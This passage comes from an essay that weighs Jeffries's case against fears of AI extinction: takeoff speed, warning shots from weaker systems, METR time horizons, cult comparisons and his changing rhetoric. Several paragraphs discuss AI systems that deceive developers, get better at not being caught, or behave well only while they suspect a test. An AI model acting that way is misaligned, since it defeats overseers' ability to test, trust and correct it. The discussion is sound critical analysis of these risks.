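Infinitely many generations would fit into two years, and capability would in theory become infinite. But if each generation takes at least, say, a month, because engineers need time to make chips and train models, capability never becomes infinite. The costs and delays Jeffries describes could therefore matter a great deal, provided they lengthen the loop and not just the time customers take to adopt the results.

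They would not guarantee safety, however. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially if each generation improved on the last by a larger factor, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that researchers have neglected this kind of growth. People could lose control long before capability became infinite. Jeffries assumes that progress will be slow enough for people to find and fix faults. His argument depends on that assumption, which may turn out to be right.

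### Would weaker systems give a warning?

Someone defending Jeffries could reply that weaker AI systems would misbehave before a dangerous superintelligence did, and that some would try the same things and fail publicly. The strength of this reply depends on the speed of takeoff, because people can test their methods on weaker AI first if progress is gradual but get little warning if it is sudden.

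This is a good reply, and it describes how trial and error might work even for a technology that could eventually kill everyone. But a warning helps only if the people who receive it act on it and find a remedy that still works on stronger systems. When developers catch a weak system trying to deceive them, training may make it honest or may make it better at not getting caught, and the two outcomes can look alike from outside for a while.

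The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports the reply. People found a serious fault in OpenAI's models while it could still be studied, roughly as Jeffries would predict. But they found it during a cybersecurity test, not in ordinary public use, so the case supports realistic testing at least as much as it supports his preference for releasing models to everyone.

Experts then disagreed about what danger the break-in revealed, and Anthropic changed its explanation of similar incidents with its own models. People who misidentify the cause of a problem will probably choose the wrong fix.

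The pace of AI progress is a harder problem for Jeffries. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length, which it calls a time horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In his essay on jobs that September, Jeffries quoted a programmer who still had to step in every 30 minutes to keep an AI system on track.

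METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and, as Jeffries says, a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. A horizon that doubles every seven months is not a fast takeoff either. But if that pace continued, a government that took a year to respond to an accident would be writing rules for systems that could handle tasks over three times as long as the systems involved in the accident could.

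Faults can also be hard to see because an AI system, unlike a car in a crash test, might perform better when it is being tested. AI models sometimes write in their answers or reasoning that they may be in a test. If such a model behaves well, it may be safe, or it may behave differently once the test is over.

If models behave differently when they suspect a test, laboratories can't learn everything they need to know in private, and real use becomes a more important source of evidence. That strengthens Jeffries's argument, but the same behavior also makes release more dangerous, because the first clear sign of a serious fault might come only after millions of people were relying on the model, or after its weights were on machines that nobody could reach. Jeffries can fairly say that laboratories won't find every fault, but he still has to explain why the world can survive the ones they miss.

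## The comparison with cults, and how his rhetoric changed after 2023

Much of the open-source essay is about the people who fear AI and their state of mind. Jeffries writes that effective altruists have linked up with "AI Doomsday cultists", and that the opinions of some extremists belong with the Unabomber's manifesto. Near the end he calls his opponents fanatics and defines a fanatic as someone who "can't change his mind and won't change the subject", a line he credits to Winston Churchill.

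Jeffries says people may believe in an AI apocalypse if they like, but they have no more right to make the rules than Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had to send everyone back to the farm. Kaczynski was an American mathematician who wanted to bring down industrial society, and his home-made bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995. His views overlap with fears about AI on one point, since he warned that people might come to depend on machines so completely that they couldn't turn them off. But he opposed modern technology in general, while many people who fear superintelligence like technology and want to stop only one kind of machine. Scott Alexander, for example, thinks society was too timid about nuclear power.

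Jeffries's insults aren't very consistent. He compares his opponents to a cult, whose members believe its prophecy, but he also calls fear of AI "just a con job", which implies that the people spreading it know it is false. In a kinder passage he compares his opponents to badly trained AIs, which have a false picture of the world because they learned from the wrong data. He thinks his opponents mostly mean well but are dangerous anyway, which is close to what they say about AI.

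### Why he says nobody has to answer them

Jeffries concludes that people don't have to debate the doomers on the merits or in their own terms. If someone screams that the sky is made of ice cream and carrots are poison, he says, he doesn't have to spend a nanosecond on the argument, because it has no merits. "That's the thinking of cults," he adds. He then quotes from Nilanjana Roy's Financial Times review of *Cultish*, a book on the language of fanaticism by the linguist and journalist Amanda Montell. According to Roy, Montell argues that cults hold people together with insider language far more than with brainwashing. Jeffries takes this to mean that anyone who uses the doomers' vocabulary has already fallen into their trap.

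Jeffries's point about language has some merit. A term like p(doom) makes a guess sound like a measurement, and newcomers who pick up the term may also come to think the probability can be measured. But nearly every group with a shared interest has its own way of talking. Montell's book covers fitness studios and sales schemes as well as Jonestown, and Linux programmers have plenty of jargon. Jeffries himself ends by telling readers to trust in open software and never in closed, and that they "are the revolution". Insider talk and a call to struggle aren't enough to make a group a cult, since the open-source movement has both.

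The ice-cream comparison is worse, because anyone can check that claim by looking at the sky. It is fair to ignore plainly false claims, since nobody has time to refute every crank. But extinction by AI isn't plainly false, and many AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Someone has to examine an argument to know that it has no merits, and that may mean learning some of the vocabulary. In Field's survey, the experts who worried least were also the least familiar with the basic concepts, and following Jeffries's advice would keep them from learning those concepts.

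Jeffries doesn't follow the advice himself. In the same essay he attacks the 95% figure, brings in the Münchhausen trilemma and argues that laboratories can't find every fault in private. All three respond to the substance of the case for doom, and the last is a good argument. Earlier that year he had written 5,000 words in reply to a single article about slowing down.

### How far the comparison holds

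Jeffries uses the word "cult", though "millenarian" would be more exact for the likeness he has in mind. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot uses the historian Frederic Baumgartner's definition of millennialism as belief in a coming "fundamental transformation of society". Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public announcements that the end of the world was near. Most came from Jewish, Christian or Muslim believers, and Thelot sees the AI doomers as newcomers to the same tradition.

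The comparison with cults fits in some respects. Yudkowsky warned of the danger years before most people had heard of it, and his followers treat his early writings with a respect that outsiders can find odd. He foresees a near and total end, brought about by a being far more powerful than any human. Soares's decision not to save for retirement would make sense to a believer who doesn't plant next year's crop because he expects the world to end first.

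But millenarian movements usually promise that the faithful will be saved, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who saw it coming. They also think this can be avoided, and they want governments to stop work on superintelligence.

The "debate" that Jeffries quotes, about whether the chance of doom is nearer 20% or 95%, also counts against the comparison with cults. Cults don't usually argue in public about whether their central prophecy has only a 20% chance of coming true. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the line about fanatics either, because he set out in 2000 to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible and later changed his mind about how dangerous it would be.

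Thelot also points out that AI optimists and doomers tell much the same story, in which machines overtake human intelligence and an "intelligence explosion" follows, but disagree about whether it leads to abundance or ruin. This is awkward for Jeffries. His essay set in 2069 describes a pill that kills cancer so fast that patients are back at work the day after treatment. AI has "moved inside and merged with us", and he writes of engines that "make scarcity disappear". This is closer to the paradise the old movements promised than anything the doomers offer. He does expect to get there by ordinary engineering, and says that fusion power will come from a long chain of solved problems rather than one miracle. Still, his cancer forecast isn't refuted by sounding like heaven. A critic would have to ask whether such a drug is possible, and the forecast that AI will kill everyone has to be judged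 in the same way.

The 200 failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust the next person who works out a date from scripture, but they are much weaker evidence about AI. The list could never have included a success, because nobody would have been left to write it down, and most of the prophets were reasoning about something unrelated to AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, remarked in a discussion of such arguments that people who argue by analogy "at least need to use close analogies". Another, a teacher, complained that whenever they say children are not doing well, someone quotes Plato on the youth of his day. Even if Plato was wrong about young Athenians, that isn't evidence about how today's pupils are doing.

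A better version of the objection is that people in every age think theirs is special, and nearly all of them are wrong. Alexander answers it in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply to the essayist Freddie deBoer. He says the odds depend on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes don't depend on what people are doing. If human history is 300,000 years long and a person lives for 100, the chance that its biggest asteroid strike falls in that person's lifetime is 100 / 300,000, or about 0.03%. The chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now is higher, because it depends on how many people are alive, and about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

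For events that depend on technology, Alexander counts advances in technology and wealth instead of years or people. A rough example shows how much difference this makes. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, then over an 80-year life it grows by a factor of:

1.03⁸⁰ ≈ 10.6

By the end of that life, about 90% of all the economic growth in history will have happened during it. Nobody could have built a dangerous AI in the year 1000, so an AI catastrophe is much more likely to fall in a modern lifetime than the figure for asteroids suggests. This doesn't show that one will happen, but it makes "people always think the end is near" a weak reason for ruling it out.

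Followers of the old prophecies could also do little but wait for the date, whereas people can already test parts of the case for AI doom. If models keep getting more capable and never deceive anyone or resist correction, the doomers will have been wrong about something important. Their willingness to admit it would be a much better test for a cult than how they talk.

### From ridicule to the price of caution

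Jeffries wrote the open-source essay at the height of the fight over AI laws, and his tone was different before and after it. The approximate dates from 2025 on come mainly from Reletter's *Future History*, a directory entry that shows how long ago each recent issue of his newsletter appeared.

| Date | Text | What he does with the fear of AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | "Let's Speed Up AI" | Answers an article urging a slowdown |
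| Spring 2023, probably April | Interview on The Futurists | Calls the fear overblown |
| Autumn 2023 | "It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again" | Calls his opponents cultists and fanatics |
| First half of 2025 or shortly before | "American Decel" | Asks why promised technologies never came |
| About August 2025 | "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine" | Counts what opposition to technology has cost |
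| 2025 | "Technophobia has a body count" | Does the same, for Freethink |
| About October 2025 | "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" | Answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book |

While he was at Stability AI, Jeffries appeared on the podcast The Futurists in an episode about the "doomsayers" attacking ChatGPT. According to the podcast's summary, he argued that people had adapted to disruptive technologies before, but that learning to live with another intelligence might be a bit more challenging. This concession is missing from his later essays.

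By 2025 he left less room for exceptions. In *Technophobia has a body count*, Jeffries lists earlier panics, from scribes who he says smashed Gutenberg's presses to the painter Paul Delaroche, who declared painting dead when he saw an early photograph. He writes that people always say this time is different, but "Every time, it's a rerun." The people on his list, however, feared losing their work or their art, as some of them did, and none of them predicted that everyone would die.

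"American Decel" takes its title from a slang word for someone who wants to slow technology down. He starts it by complaining that people were promised flying cars and moon colonies and got "idiots dancing on TikTok", and then imagines a different past. He does this again in "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine", which has almost the same opening as the Freethink piece and is evidently an earlier version of it. Both start in a "very different 2025", with supersonic planes and no climate crisis, and blame the Luddites for its absence. (The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Jeffries uses the name for anyone who obstructs technology.)

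In the Freethink version, he gives figures for the loss. President George W. Bush restricted federal money for embryonic stem-cell research in 2001, and the restriction lasted until 2009. American biologists moved abroad or relied on private grants. Jeffries cites a 2011 paper which estimated that this delayed the first stem-cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and for macular degeneration, a cause of blindness, by at least five years. He also discusses Golden Rice, which two European scientists modified to supply vitamin A. They had a prototype in 1999. By his figures, a lack of the vitamin blinds half a million children a year. No country approved the rice for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021, and it reversed the decision three years later.

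This is a much better kind of argument than calling people cultists, because a reader can check it, but some of it is wrong. Jeffries says researchers from NASA and Columbia University found that America's nuclear reactors had prevented 1.8 million early deaths since 1971, and that two or three times as many reactors would have prevented another two to four million. But the researchers, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, were counting deaths prevented by reactors worldwide, and American reactors have supplied only about a third of the world's nuclear electricity. His estimate of the lives lost because America didn't build more reactors is probably several times too high. He also weakens his own case by saying that the average radiation dose after the accident at Three Mile Island was not much higher than that from a chest X-ray, when it was actually lower.

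Jeffries also chose his examples with hindsight. He thinks all of these technologies turned out to be safe, so caution looks like pure loss. A fair account would include thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe, and the company selling it thought she was holding up progress. Most American families escaped harm because she refused to approve it.

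Jeffries's largest number has a similar fault. Citing the writer James Pethokoukis, he says the American economy would now be worth $54 trillion a year instead of $27 trillion if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. This treats every rule made since then as part of the problem, including the ones that reduced the power station pollution he complains about in the same essay.

Jeffries mentions AI doom in only one clause of the Freethink piece, where he warns against passing "restrictive laws out of fantasy fears of AI killing us all". His emphasis had shifted from the foolishness of the prediction to the harm of acting on it. The magazine's editors can't fully explain this, because he had made the same case in his own newsletter. But the shift was limited. He was already writing about lost benefits in 2023, when he hoped AI would prevent road deaths and said his opponents saw five clouds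 and missed the blue sky behind them. He also kept using insults, though the "doomsayers" and "rabid anti-tech fanatics" in the 2069 essay are people who oppose gene editing.

Jeffries may have thought he was winning the argument about extinction. *How anti AI propaganda hurts the public*, by another defender of AI, describes a British group's study of alarming messages about AI. The study found that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. The piece credits "our community" with beating back the extinction argument. If Jeffries agreed, he had less reason to keep attacking that argument and more reason to write about work, as he did in September 2025.

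### "If We Build It, Everyone Lives"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that same month, and Jeffries turned the title around in an essay about a month later. He opens by remarking that only some people would "see a miracle and call it a monster", then tells his readers that they are among the luckiest people who have ever lived. He may well be right about that, but it doesn't answer the book, because people can have been very lucky so far and still be about to make a terrible mistake.

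A reply would have to address how developers make these systems. Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a discussion with Soares about the book that October, included the question of whether anyone can predict a system that people have "grown" rather than "crafted". Nobody chose each weight in a language model for a known purpose, the way an engineer chooses the parts of a bridge.

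The episode also discussed a comparison between AI training and human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar meant energy. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which give the taste without the energy. Evolution "trained" people to get energy, but they ended up wanting the sweetness that came with it, and the difference hardly showed until they were clever enough to make sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that merely went along with helpfulness in training.

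Jeffries begins to answer this in his 2023 essay, where he calls for more people to study "these digital minds". If they learned to read a model's aims from its weights, it would matter less that nobody had designed those aims. He could add that developers, unlike evolution, plan ahead, test their models and retrain them when they dislike the results. These are serious points, but they are strongest for systems that people can still test reliably, and the book is about later systems.

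Jeffries's own argument for optimism has less to do with the book. "Everyone Lives" seems to rest on his belief that more intelligence is better in nearly every case. In 2023 he defended this belief by asking whether anyone wishes their supply chain were dumber or cancer were harder to defeat. Nobody does, but a supply chain is supposed to do what its owners want. Very few people wish for a cleverer burglar, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about intelligence that, like the burglar's, works for someone else.

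After that essay, Jeffries returned to writing about his own work. In "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code", from about November 2025, he reported that almost every senior engineer he knew was now writing very little code, which he said had not been true six months earlier. His report is striking because he had argued in September that friction would slow AI down. His next essay, from about January 2026, was about how AI had changed his writing.

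That was still the newest issue on Reletter's list in June 2026, and none of the five pieces that Freethink listed in August is about AI doom. Jeffries seems to have published no essay on it in 2026, at least up to the summer. The argument came back in September, when Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that the fear had spread beyond fringe forums and Bay Area dinner parties, and that his family was constantly messaging him about it. Siegler was not convinced, and thought that nobody knew what would happen, least of all the people making the predictions.

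Jeffries had warned in 2023 that a simple message of fear would catch on with ordinary people. When alarm did spread, he could say he had predicted it, but he could no longer call the worried a "tiny minority". Part of the alarm came from Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. That objection is fair, but Coxon's warning could still be true.
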